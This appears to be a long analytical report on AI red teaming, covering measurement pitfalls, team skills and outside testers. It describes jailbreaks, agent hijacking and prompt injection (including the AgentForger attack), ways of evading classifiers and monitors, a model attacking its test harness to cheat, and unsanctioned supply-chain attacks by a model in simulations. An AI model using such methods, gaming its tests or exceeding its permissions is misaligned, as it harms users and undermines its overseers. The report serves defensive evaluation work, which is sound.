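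Such a test also needs many people. Suppose a scam written by a person fools 5% of those who receive it, and the team wants to know whether a model's version fools 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, the team needs about 430 people in each group. It can't reuse them to test the next model, because by then they know the trick.

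Employees are the easiest people for an internal team to reach, but some tests would be unfair to them. If a red team sent its company's engineers fake job offers to see who would run a stranger's code, it would also find out who wanted to leave. Few engineers would trust the security team again, even if it promised not to tell their managers. It would help if an outside firm ran the test and reported only totals, but in a small team the totals might still identify someone.

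Real attackers benefit from the same embarrassment. Segal points out that an employee who suspects a job interview was a trap has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to looking for another job. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such an interview. He says he has no information on whether this happened at Binance.

He also doubts that people can be taught to recognise a fake interview. Real coding interviews ask candidates to download and run software, and a fake employer can have a website and plausible staff profiles. "Anyone offering a reliable tell is guessing," he told The Jerusalem Post. If he is right, a company may learn more from testing what happens after an engineer runs the malicious code, and it can do this with the engineer's full knowledge.

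### When two scores can't be compared

Because the deceptions and the testers keep changing, companies end up with many success rates from different tests. Microsoft researchers Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons of these rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. Their main example is jailbreaks.

They compare the problem to a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years, and 40% of patients on the old drug are alive after three, nobody can say which drug is better, because the two survival rates cover different periods.

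Research on jailbreaks contains comparisons of this kind. One study reported that its new method succeeded 89% of the time against a version of Meta's Llama 2, compared with 31% for an older method. The researchers collected 392 answers to each harmful request with the new method and used software to pick the most promising one, but they collected only one answer per request with the older method. A request with a 1% chance of working each time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts (1 − 0.99³⁹²). The new method may be better, but we can't tell from those two success rates.

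Chouldechova and colleagues then tried no jailbreak. They sent 160 harmful requests to a smaller version of Llama 2, 50 times each, at a setting that makes the model's answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model. This comparison is also approximate, because the two studies judged success with different software, but it suggests that much of the apparent power of the sophisticated methods came from repeated attempts.

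Scores can also differ because the requests are not equally harmful. That other study had ten requests in a category for political activities that OpenAI's rules prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answers harmless questions would look unsafe on such a test.

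The judge can distort a comparison even when everything else matches. Let α be the true success rate. Suppose the judge correctly recognises a share *t* of the real successes, and wrongly counts a share *f* of the failures as successes. The rate it reports will on average be

*t*α + *f*(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which attacks actually succeed half the time. The judge labels about 80% of the answers from each system correctly, but its labels give an attack success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge detects 76% of the successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes for the first system, while for the second it detects 90% and miscounts 30%. The second system looks much less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. A company that wants to compare two products should therefore have people check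 a sample of the judge's decisions for each one separately.

Social engineering makes some test results easier to judge and others harder. Software can check whether an email assistant sent data to a stranger, but it is much harder to judge whether a model's scam script would convince a frightened pensioner, and two judges could easily disagree.

Red teaming is still useful for finding weaknesses. Chouldechova and colleagues don't criticize tests with only that aim, since one successful attack is enough to reveal a weakness. They criticize companies that use attack success rates to claim that one system is safer than another, or safer than it was last year.

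### Being deceived and doing damage

OpenAI does not expect to recognise every lie, so it designs its products to limit the damage when a lie succeeds. It compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will invent complaints or make threats, so the employer assumes they will sometimes fool the worker and has a computer system cap the refunds.

ChatGPT has a similar safeguard called Safe Url. If the model is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation, the system either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the model to find another way. OpenAI considers this general approach effective, but gives no figures for how often it fails.

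A test of such a product has to measure two things. The chance that an attack causes harm is the chance that it deceives the agent, multiplied by the chance that the harmful action then goes through. Consider two email assistants:

| | Chance of deceiving the agent | Chance that the action then goes through | Chance of harm per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant with a confirmation step | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
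| Assistant without one | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The assistant without a confirmation step is ten times as dangerous as the one with it, but a red team that measured only deception would report that it was five times as safe.

Measuring only the harm would also be a mistake. The confirmation step keeps harm low in the assistant that has it, but an attacker can still deceive that assistant half the time. If a product manager removes the step because customers find it annoying, the chance of harm per attack rises from 1% to 50%. A team that had recorded only the 1% would not have foreseen this increase.

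The team also has to measure, under realistic conditions, how often users wrongly approve suspicious transfers. Users might approve 2% of them when the requests are crude, but an email that deceives the agent may also deceive the user, especially if it mentions a real project and a real colleague. If users approve 30% of the transfers that follow such an email, the chance of harm is 15% (0.5 × 0.3), and the assistant with the confirmation step becomes the more dangerous of the two. The team therefore needs to test users on cases in which the agent has already been deceived, while the users are busy with something else.

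## Which skills does the work need, and which are missing?

To test the email assistant against a patient fraudster, a red team needs someone who can fake a believable message from a colleague, someone who understands the software that sends the mail, and someone who can work out how many attempts a reliable result requires. Few people can do all three, and testing some products also takes a doctor or a Khmer speaker.

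| Skill | What it finds | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Inputs that get around a model's safety training | The assistant ignores a typed command but obeys the same command in a picture |
| Software security | Faults in the programs and networks around the model | An attachment gives a stranger access to the mail server |
| Psychology and deception | Lies that models or people believe, and answers that harm a vulnerable user | The assistant sends the staff list to someone posing as a consultant |
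| Languages and culture | Failures in other languages, and insults that outsiders overlook | The assistant resists a trick in English but falls for it in Khmer |
| Specialist subjects, such as biology or medicine | Dangerous or mistaken content that looks fine to a layperson | A summary of a doctor's letter leaves out a warning about two drugs |
| Statistics | Whether a result could be due to chance | Successful attacks fall from six in 200 to three in 200, which proves very little |

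### Two flaws that looked useless

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web, run programs and act on websites where its user has logged in. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access, which helped its staff learn how the system was built. They later attacked the released product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they found two previously unknown software flaws. At first they thought the product's security measures prevented attackers from using either one.

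The team then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, which takes control of an AI agent, usually by prompt injection. The combination got past several AI-based protections and worked about half the time. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

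OpenAI has not published the technical details, but the general reason the attack needed both skills is familiar from computer security. An attacker can only use a flaw they can reach. For example, a guarded office building might have a broken lock on a storeroom. A locksmith might notice the lock but decide it doesn't matter, since strangers can't get past the front desk. A con artist might be able to talk an employee into running errands, but wouldn't know the storeroom was open. Together, they could send the employee to the storeroom.

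ChatGPT Agent was in the same position as the employee. A security expert who had never thought about hijacking could reasonably have classified the two flaws as harmless. Someone who knew only how to mislead models could have made the agent misbehave, but probably only within the limits the rest of the product imposed.

A company can lose such findings by keeping its records apart. Suppose its security testers have dismissed 10 flaws as unreachable, and its model testers know 12 tricks that mislead the agent without doing much damage. If the two groups sit in different departments, nobody will try any of the 120 possible pairs of a flaw and a trick. A shared list of the findings each group considers useless would take almost no effort.

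The case doesn't prove that OpenAI lacked security experts. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), several cybersecurity organisations had tested the product for prompt injection at the same time as the company's own red team. CAISI may have succeeded because of its mix of skills, or because it had more time or better luck. Its staff also used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. Models have become much better at security work since then, so a red team with few security experts can now get some of that skill from a model.

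### An ordinary flaw in an AI product

The outdated component in Microsoft's video-processing product was FFmpeg, a free program that many companies use to handle video. Finding the fault required no knowledge of AI. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the red team scanned the services behind the product, uploaded a specially made video file and found details of internal resources in the reply.

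Security specialists call this kind of flaw *server-side request forgery*. An outsider gets a company's server to send requests for them, and other machines inside the company may trust those requests because they come from that server. An attacker could have used the flaw to gain privileges that no customer should have.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite research by Weiss and others on eavesdropping. Models send their answers in small pieces. GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot encrypted the pieces, but an eavesdropper could still learn how long each one was, which was enough to reconstruct many private answers. Safety training would not have helped, because the flaw was not in the models. The companies had to change how they sent the data.

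### Biologists

Before releasing ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI asked 16 people with PhDs relevant to biosafety to try to get help with biological weapons from it. All had taken part in earlier tests of this kind. Each chose a scoring guide for a dangerous task and tried to score as high as possible.

They made 179 submissions. They thought the conversation was unsafe in 110 of them and safe but worth a second look in the other 69, including 25 in which the product had refused a harmless request. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and the company either fixed the problem or decided on review that its rules allowed the content.

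The system card reports that, before any outside filter was applied, the model gave unsafe responses to 12.1% of the difficult prompts from testers with biosafety PhDs, compared with 3.1% of a set of risky prompts that resembled ordinary traffic. The difference is only a rough measure of what the testers' expertise contributed, because OpenAI had no comparison group of skilled jailbreakers who knew no biology.

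Specialists can also tell when an alarming answer is less dangerous than it looks. Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT Agent that had some of its guardrails removed. They found that many of its answers approached expert level, but it also made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. A layperson would probably have counted the flawed answers as successful attacks.

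### Reading the results

OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT Agent would help people who knew little biology. A contractor recruited people with backgrounds in other sciences and technical fields, and each took two one-hour quizzes about producing a biological agent. They could use search engines for one quiz and ChatGPT Agent for the other.

| Subject of the quiz | Average score without ChatGPT Agent | Average score with it |
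|---|---|---|
| Abrin, a plant poison | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI concluded that the product did not have a large effect, meaning one of at least 0.6 standard deviations. The margins of error in the table imply that the true difference for abrin could be anywhere from a fall of about three percentage points to a rise of about 15 (5.8 ± 9.0). The study therefore gives fairly good evidence against a large effect but little evidence about a moderate one. The team needs someone who understands this, because a manager could easily read "no large effect" as "no effect".

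### Doctors

Medical errors are more common than weapons research, and a red team can study them without secrecy. For *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 participants (clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals). The participants wrote 376 prompts based on realistic clinical situations and tested each one on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 with internet access. The researchers later added GPT-4o, which brought the total to 1,504 answers. Six medically trained reviewers checked the answers.

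The reviewers judged 20.1% of the answers inappropriate because they were unsafe, false or biased, or violated privacy. The rate was 25.8% for GPT-3.5, 16.5% for GPT-4 and 20.4% for the newer GPT-4o. About half of the inappropriate answers contained factual errors.

Some of these errors would be obvious to anyone. When GPT-3.5 was asked to estimate when a patient would give birth, it correctly proposed adding 280 days to September 1, but gave the result as November 30. Other errors are easy to overlook. In one prompt, a psychiatrist who had phoned a patient about his medication and reached the patient's assistant asked what to say. The model wrote a warm, fluent message to the assistant that disclosed the patient's depression. A tester looking for rude or false statements would probably have approved it, but a doctor would recognise a breach of confidentiality.

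For 81 of the prompts, GPT-3.5 gave an appropriate answer but at least one newer model did not. Part of this could be chance, since each model answered each prompt only once.

All four models are now old, so the error rates are weak evidence about current products. Chang and colleagues also didn't compare clinicians with engineers, so their study can't show how much the clinicians added. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, favours teams that include clinicians, computer scientists and bioethicists, because such teams look for errors from several perspectives.

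### When an AI model marks the answers

A few specialists can't read tens of thousands of answers, so red teams often use another AI model as a judge. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that this works well for simple questions, such as whether an answer contains hate speech or explicit sexual content. They found it less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons-related science. When neither they nor a model could evaluate the content, they asked specialists to assess it. They don't report how often the AI judges were wrong.

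OpenAI has published figures for one such judge, a second model that checks ChatGPT Agent's answers about biology and decides whether they are too dangerous to show. OpenAI tested this monitor on difficult examples that biology experts had labelled. It caught 83.8% of the dangerous answers, and 64.7% of the answers it flagged were dangerous. If a red team used it to judge equally difficult answers, it would miss about one dangerous answer in six, and about a third of its alarms would be false. The monitor should do better on ordinary answers, because OpenAI's test included borderline cases and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version.

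These reports date from 2025, and models have since become much better at biology. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a pre-release OpenAI model on practical molecular biology, the model scored 56.2%, higher than every human specialist who had taken the test. But judging answers also requires knowing the company's rules and estimating what a particular user could do with an answer, which a biology exam doesn't measure. A red team could have its AI judge and two specialists mark the same hundred answers. If the judge agrees with each specialist about as often as the specialists agree with each other, it can do most of the marking.

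### Attacks in other languages

Microsoft used only English in the final stage of training for its Phi-3.5 models, which includes safety training. Its red team then tested the models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over to the other three languages surprisingly well. But all four languages have plenty of training text, and the researchers want more tests in languages that have less.

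Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, has organised two such tests. In late 2024 it invited 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries. They acted as ordinary users and looked for cultural bias in four models. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) found that 69.4% of the successful attempts were in regional languages and 30.6% in English.

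The 69.4% sounds worse than it is because it is a share of the successes, and would rise if testers tried more often, or more skilfully, in their own language. IMDA acknowledges that the testers' language skills influenced the figure.

The second test, in January 2026, counted attempts as well as successes. More than 80 people from 14 countries tried to get simulated AI products to reveal secret text. They attempted the same seven puzzles in English and in a regional language. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) divides their attacks into four kinds.

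| Kind of attack | Success rate in English | Average in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Phrasing that hides what the user wants | 48% | 59% |
| Unusual spelling or encoding | 22% | 53% |
| Politeness, authority and local custom | 38% | 26% |
| Disguising the request as a technical task | 46% | 47% |

Unusual spelling and encoding worked more than twice as often in regional languages as in English, while disguised technical tasks worked about equally well in both. Appeals to politeness and authority worked better in English, although many people would expect safety training to be weakest against local customs. Testers could reuse what they learned from a puzzle in one language when they tried it in the other, so the comparison isn't perfect. The products also ran on two fairly small open models, so the rates may not apply to the strongest models.

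The testers' experience suggests that a company can't just translate its English attacks. The Vietnamese team solved the easy puzzles within 30 minutes but had much less success when it sent Vietnamese prompts to products set up in other languages, such as Malay. Singaporean testers found that everyday Malay worked better than formal Malay translated from English. A Japanese tester, however, succeeded with a very formal request that resembled an official instruction. Native speakers have a feel for which style to try, so they can write attacks that are missing from a translated list, which has only one style.

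Luck also played a part. A Cambodian tester asked the same question in Khmer twice, with only the secret text changed. The product withheld the secret one time, but the other time it revealed it and added that the tester shouldn't tell anyone. IMDA thinks unfamiliar characters in the secret text may have caused the leak, but a model's answers also vary from one run to the next.

### Who should attack and who should judge

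A model can also insult a group of people in a way that only its members notice. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) examined whether testers do better when they belong to the group concerned. 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a model, and some tried to draw out hate speech or stereotypes about people of a particular race or gender. Members of the targeted group carried out half of these attacks, and outsiders carried out the rest.

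Members were not significantly more successful as attackers, but they judged the results differently. They thought the model broke the hate speech rule in 50% of the relevant conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the rates were 44% and 41%, a gap that could be due to chance. The paper gives two combined rates for outsiders (30% in the text and 39% in a table), so the separate rates for each rule are safer to use.

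Members objected more often than outsiders to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders objected more often when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. Positive stereotypes also led to biased answers in Singapore's first challenge, for example when testers asked models which South Korean province had the prettiest people.

Nobody can independently check who was right, but the people a remark is about seem to have the best claim to decide whether it insults them. If so, a small red team could have whoever is available carry out the attacks and save its limited budget for judges from the groups concerned. The study tested one model, in English, in January 2024, so a company should repeat the comparison before relying on it elsewhere.

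### Do employees lack the training?

Majumdar and colleagues write that most employee red teamers have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical subjects, but they offer no new data to support this. They cite *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), an essay by four researchers at Microsoft Research, which says only that employees "may have little training" in these subjects. The essay also says that it isn't based on a particular empirical study or on inside information from Microsoft.

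The claim could still be true. Gillespie and colleagues argue that companies don't ask for such expertise or reward it. They note that when OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, most came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. Most of the people in the Chinese interviews were new to red teaming, but Microsoft's team is far more varied, and a few examples can't establish what most red teamers know.

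Counting job vacancies would not settle the question either. A company that doesn't advertise for linguists will have no unfilled posts for them, however badly it needs them. A better survey would ask red teamers, for example, how often they judge answers in a language they can't read or on a subject they never studied, and whether they have anyone to consult.

Weidinger and colleagues measured a different gap, in testers' knowledge of ordinary use. They used software to sort nearly 15,000 conversations by topic. These came from STAR, two earlier red-teaming exercises, and a real product whose users had flagged them as undesirable. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 30% of the conversations that users had flagged, but no more than 1.3% of those from any of the three exercises.

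A gap this wide suggests that testers think much more about what a malicious user would ask than about what an ordinary customer would. Red teams don't have to match users' complaints, many of which are probably about unhelpful answers rather than harmful ones, but bad advice can also do harm.

### What experts get wrong

Hiring a specialist doesn't guarantee a correct judgment, because specialists often disagree, and a company that consults only one may never learn of the disagreement. In Singapore's first challenge, the experts submitted 2,209 answers that they thought showed bias, and trained annotators rejected 40% of them. In STAR, the annotators' agreement scored 0.50, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. OpenAI warns that its rules on biology may conflict with experts' assessments, because the field has no full consensus on research that could serve both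 medicine and weapons.

STAR handled disagreement between raters well. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read the conversation and both sets of reasons, then gave a rating and an explanation. The researchers kept all three ratings, so a minority view was not lost in an average.

Individual experts also know less than experts do as a group. OpenAI has a test of the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, much of which is familiar only to people who work in the field. The experts' consensus answers scored 80%, while an individual with a PhD who did better than four-fifths of the others scored 63%. For a difficult question, three specialists working for one day may be more useful than one specialist working for three.

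Specialists may also misunderstand AI models, as the psychologists did when they advised the makers of the therapy app. Chang and colleagues think clinicians should work with technical experts, partly to learn how much a model's answers vary and how readily it agrees with the user. A doctor who asks, "This rash is harmless, isn't it?" may get a yes, when a neutral question might have got a better answer. This is a real weakness, since patients ask leading questions too, but the doctor might wrongly report it as a gap in the model's knowledge of rashes.

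### Hiring, training or pairing

A company that lacks a skill can hire a specialist, train its staff, or pair a specialist with a red teamer. Suppose a model has a dangerous weakness in biology. To find it, a tester has to get the model to produce the dangerous answer and then recognise the danger. The invented figures below show how the two steps combine.

| Who does the test | Chance of getting the answer | Chance of recognising it | Chance of finding the weakness |
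|---|---|---|---|
| A biologist | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| A jailbreak expert | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| A jailbreak expert with some training in biology | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| The biologist and the untrained jailbreak expert, working separately | – | – | 33% |
| The same two people, working together | 60% | 90% | 54% |

Pairing works much better because each person does the step the other is bad at. Real pairs will do worse than this if they spend half the day explaining things to each other, or better if the biologist suggests questions the jailbreak expert would never have asked.

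The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used a mixed team of this kind to test OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. Its members knew either AI red teaming or biosecurity. Over four rounds of attack and repair, they found seven universal jailbreaks that OpenAI could reproduce in early versions of ChatGPT Agent. Each jailbreak worked across many kinds of forbidden request. The result doesn't show how much the mix of skills helped, because the institute also had inside information, including the reasoning of the models that monitored the product.

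Training can teach the basics quickly. Before Singapore's second challenge, the linguists, sociologists and engineers attended a practical session on how AI products work and how attackers approach them. Everyone then solved at least one puzzle in each language, but only six solved all 14. The session may not explain these results, because there was no untrained group for comparison and some participants already worked in cybersecurity.

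Specialists can also write down some of what they know. Microsoft's red team has been working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots treat people in distress. The guidelines describe situations to act out, give examples of acceptable and risky answers, and list possible harms by severity. They let a generalist handle the common cases and call a psychologist for the rest. But the generalist may not recognise a harm that the guidelines left out, so the psychologist should also check a random sample of the answers the generalist passed.

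It makes sense to hire people permanently for skills every product needs, such as software security and statistics. A virologist would have little to do at a company that sells email assistants, so it makes more sense to bring one in for a week. According to Gillespie and colleagues, AI companies often reward outside experts with prestige, job opportunities or free use of their models instead of money. These rewards will attract some enthusiasts, but a busy hospital doctor is more likely to give up a week if paid.

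Even a generous budget won't cover every combination of skills. If the email assistant works in 20 languages and summarises medical, legal and financial letters, testers need to cover 60 combinations of language and subject. A company might find a Khmer-speaking doctor for a few days, but it won't employ one permanently for this purpose, let alone specialists for the other 59 combinations.

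## What do outside testers find that internal teams miss?

Outside testers test a system without working for its developer. Some are government scientists who see safeguards before release, and others are customers who find a fault by accident. A company that can't employ a Khmer-speaking doctor can still ask one to test its email assistant.

| Outside testers | Access | Time | Independence | Numbers |
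|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Often deep, including unreleased safeguards | Weeks or months, sometimes across several models | The developer doesn't employ them but decides what they see | A small expert team |
| Hired specialists | A test version that shows what the safeguards block | About a month | The developer chooses them and pays them | A few firms |
| Entrants in competitions and bounties | Usually what a customer would see | From under an hour to about two months | They choose their methods, but the organiser sets the targets and prizes | Hundreds or thousands |
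| Unsolicited researchers | The released product | As long as they like | They choose their own targets | Anyone |

### Jailbreaks in every system

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The jailbroken models gave forbidden information about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

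Some systems have become much harder to break. AISI tried to get help with biological misuse from two models released six months apart. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, about 40 times the effort.

That comparison covers only two models and one of the best-defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of AISI's red team, reports that one model resisted requests for biological misuse for about five hours and other harmful requests for about ten minutes. AISI thinks the difference comes from how much work companies put into particular defences. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how often attacks succeeded.

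AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks in 2026. It took six hours to develop one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), red team head Xander Davies described what happens after such a find: "They try to fix it, report something back to us."

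OpenAI and AISI went through several rounds of attack and repair on the next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and that some worked over long tasks such as developing an attack on a software flaw. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI had also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, so it seems unlikely that AISI succeeded only because OpenAI hadn't looked.

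### How much the testers could see

AISI's testers had help that a criminal would not get. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the access they had when they tested the company's protections against biological misuse from May to August 2025. They had access to the monitoring models' reasoning, OpenAI's internal policies, prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models with some guardrails removed. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, and its engineers met the testers about once a week.

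The testers produced more than a dozen detailed reports, some about gaps in the product's configuration that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. A team that tested only the model's answers would have missed these gaps. By the end, AISI still found universal jailbreaks, but developing one set off so many moderation flags that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished.

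AISI's times therefore don't measure how long a criminal would need. A criminal without this access might need weeks and lose several accounts along the way, but criminals far outnumber AISI's testers.

AISI's testers knew a great deal about the safeguards and kept getting past them. If internal teams miss attacks that AISI finds, inside knowledge is probably not the main reason, although a researcher in the Chinese interviews suspected that knowing how developers trained a model makes testers less creative. Differences in time, skill and what an employer wants to hear are more likely explanations.

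### When the insiders did better

OpenAI also hires private firms. Four tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month from June 2026, and OpenAI says that before the launch it dealt with everything they found. When four firms tested its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, they found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria for severity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's own searches found new jailbreaks, which got the model to help develop attacks on software.

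The insiders probably had an advantage because they could read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, while the outside firms learned only which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. We can't tell how large the advantage was, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the jailbreaks found in its own searches would have met the criteria it applied to the firms. Those criteria were demanding because an attack had to unlock forbidden behaviour, and OpenAI then checked how much of its skill the model kept.

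In a different outside test of Astra, SecureBio sent it biology requests, including some that SecureBio thought a safe model should refuse. Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of those, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of the previous model. About one in six still got some kind of answer. Not all of the answers were equally risky, and a company may reasonably disagree with SecureBio about which requests to refuse. But a reader who knew only that four firms had found no serious jailbreak might not have expected so many requests to get through.

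OpenAI prefers firms that have worked on several of its launches, because they already know its rules and systems. This saves time, but a firm that returns for every launch may gradually start looking for problems in the same places as the company. It also has a reason to avoid displeasing the company, because it could lose its contract. A company that uses four firms could reduce both problems by replacing one at each launch.

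### Competitions and bounties

AISI and Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran a public competition in 2025 to attack AI agents. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, says the competition identified 62,000 vulnerabilities, but this is the number of successful attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attempts on 22 agents in 44 scenarios, so about one in 29 worked. If every agent appeared in every scenario, there were 968 pairings, with an average of 64 successes each. Many entrants must have exploited the same weaknesses.

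Developers can reuse the attacks after a competition ends. Gray Swan selected 1,810 attacks from competitions in early 2026 and tried them on OpenAI's models. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. An internal team could not easily have written such a varied set, though it will become less useful over time, like any other fixed test.

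*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used a bounty to test these classifiers, which are filters that check what users send to a model and what the model sends back. Over about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten, and nobody found one. However, this early version refused a great many harmless questions, which made it harder to break but also less useful.

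In February 2025 Anthropic put a more practical version online for a week. This time 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight levels. Four got through every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Chance could explain why the second version looked weaker. If testers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they will find none in 3,000 hours about 44% of the time (e^(−3000/3700)). Government testers also got past the classifiers. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, attacked several versions of them on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found universal jailbreaks and ways to disguise forbidden text, and Anthropic changed the system's design in response.

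Public events can reach people who would never enter a contest for professional jailbreakers. At the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight language models. Each person had 50 minutes, which favoured attacks that work quickly and left no time to find weaknesses that take a week to appear. Singapore's two challenges had far fewer participants but chose them for their languages and knowledge of local culture, so they are a better model for a company that wants to fill a particular gap.

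### Flaws found after release

In February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited number of people access to a new chatbot in its Bing search engine. Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, talked to it for about two hours. The chatbot said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft explained that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and temporarily capped each session at five turns. The company also admitted that it hadn't fully foreseen people using the chatbot for entertainment.

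Microsoft's AI red team had existed since 2018. A user could find this fault without technical skill, just by having a long conversation of a kind the company had not expected from users of a search engine.

A more recent flaw did take skill. In June 2026 Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells security for AI agents, found a way to plant an agent inside another organisation through OpenAI's ChatGPT Workspace Agents. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw That Could Let Attackers Forge an AI* describes the attack, which Zenity named AgentForger. The attack relied on an old kind of web flaw in which a malicious link makes a visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended. Here, the request created an AI agent that had the victim's access and followed the attacker's instructions.

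The victim had to be logged in, have a service such as email connected, and click the link. After that, the agent could keep working unnoticed. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) describes a dozen demonstrations, including one in which the agent sent phishing messages to colleagues and created more agents like itself. As with the two flaws CAISI combined in ChatGPT Agent, a tester needed to understand both ordinary software and AI agents.

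Zenity reported the flaw on June 4 through OpenAI's programme on Bugcrowd, a platform that passes researchers' reports to companies. OpenAI acknowledged the report within a day and had fixed the flaw by June 8. The fix took so little time that OpenAI would presumably have made it before the release if its own team had found the flaw.

Outsiders can also find a fault by choosing a different test. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes extremely difficult hacking exercises in which a model could cheat by attacking the software running them. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack of this kind in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra in none. OpenAI cautioned that this was limited evidence about other tasks.

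On September 28, less than four weeks after Astra's release, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned *supply-chain attacks* more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests gave the model different opportunities to misbehave. AISI probably thought to test for supply-chain attacks because an AI agent had tried one on real software during AISI's own testing in July.

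### A fair comparison

All these outsiders found something, but that doesn't prove that outsiders are better at finding weaknesses, because most of them tested a product after its own red team had finished. If a product has 100 weaknesses, the internal team might find 90, which the engineers fix, and outsiders might then find four of the remaining ten. The public would hear only about the outsiders' four discoveries, although the insiders found more than 20 times as many.

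Companies rarely publish the weaknesses they find themselves. OpenAI says its searches found additional jailbreaks in Astra but doesn't say how many. Outside testers' failures are just as hard to count, since few researchers report that they tested a product and found nothing.

Outside testers also often put in more hours. The 3,000 hours spent on Anthropic's first bounty equal seven and a half weeks of full-time work for a team of ten, and few internal teams get that long to test one safeguard. If bounty participants find something that an internal team missed in one week, the extra time alone may explain why.

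To isolate the effect of being an insider, an experiment would need to separate working for the company from knowing how the product works. Four groups could do this:

| | Full briefing on the safeguards | No briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | The product's own red team | A red team from another part of the company |
| Outsiders | Outside testers who receive the same information | Outside testers who see only the product |

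The organisers would use a preliminary test to match the groups for skill, then give each group the same version of the product and the same number of hours. Judges would assess the findings without knowing who had made them. If employees and outsiders with the same briefing performed differently, that would suggest an effect of incentives or shared habits. Comparing the briefed and unbriefed groups would show whether inside knowledge helps testers or narrows their search.

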